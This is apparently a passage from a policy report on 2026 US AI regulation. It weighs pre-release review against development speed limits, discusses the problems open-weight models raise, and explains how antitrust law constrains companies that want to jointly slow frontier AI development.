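Opponents of requiring approval before release warn that Chinese developers would overtake American ones during the reviews. The risk depends on whether a rule delays releases or slows development. A two-month review postpones each release by two months, but the delays don't accumulate because the developer can work on its next model in the meantime. A limit on how fast abilities may grow would cause losses that do accumulate. An American developer with a six-month lead, held to three-quarters of its rival's pace, would lose three months of that lead each year and all of it in two years.

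This makes the speed limit in the SAFE AI Act the riskiest federal proposal for a country acting alone, and a short review the least risky. Compulsory tests that run alongside the developer's own might cause almost no delay. A foreign company that wants to sell in the United States could face the same review, as Chinese and American developers do under European law. The accord burdens its signatories least, which may be why they signed it so quickly.

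### Open-weight models

The argument for checking before release is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights. The accord asks companies to monitor their models in use, but they cannot monitor copies that other people run on their own computers. Its signatories are all American, so it doesn't apply to the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open models.

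An American approval system would also not stop people from downloading Chinese models unless it were coordinated with controls in other countries. It would still give defenders some time to install patches, since AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking skill by several months. A few months would help less against biological weapons, because the human body can't be patched like software. Governments would need agreements with other countries to keep the weights from spreading at all.

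### Why companies that want to slow down cite antitrust law

By September several developers had called for the industry to pace frontier development, but antitrust law limited their ability to agree on this among themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts are especially strict about agreements to produce less. If three companies promised each other not to release a better model for six months, customers would have fewer good products to choose from, much as they would under a cartel. Customers who sue and win can collect three times their losses.

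Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the law assumes that competition serves the public and leaves it to Congress to make exceptions. The White House can't make an exception informally. In a 1940 case, oil companies said officials had known of and approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices, but the court ruled that this gave them no immunity.

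Much cooperation is still legal. Engineers at two companies can warn each other about a flaw in a common test environment, and companies can usually write safety standards together if they don't use them to shut out rivals. A company can also slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November. The legal risk begins when one company makes its pause depend on another's promise, but that condition is also what would make a joint pause effective.

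On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

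The subscribers' case looks difficult because they must prove an agreement, and several people saying the same thing in public is weak evidence of one. But even a weak case can lead lawyers to tell their clients to stop talking to one another. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, since companies allowed to discuss when to release their models could easily go on to discuss prices. Guidance could list the safety topics that are acceptable to discuss, but it would not protect a company from a private lawsuit.

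Independent auditors could reduce the need for such talks, because a company could learn about its rivals' safeguards from published audits instead of asking them about their plans. The companies would still need a rule that applies to all of them for a long joint delay. If Congress set that rule, they would be obeying a law and would not need an agreement with each other.
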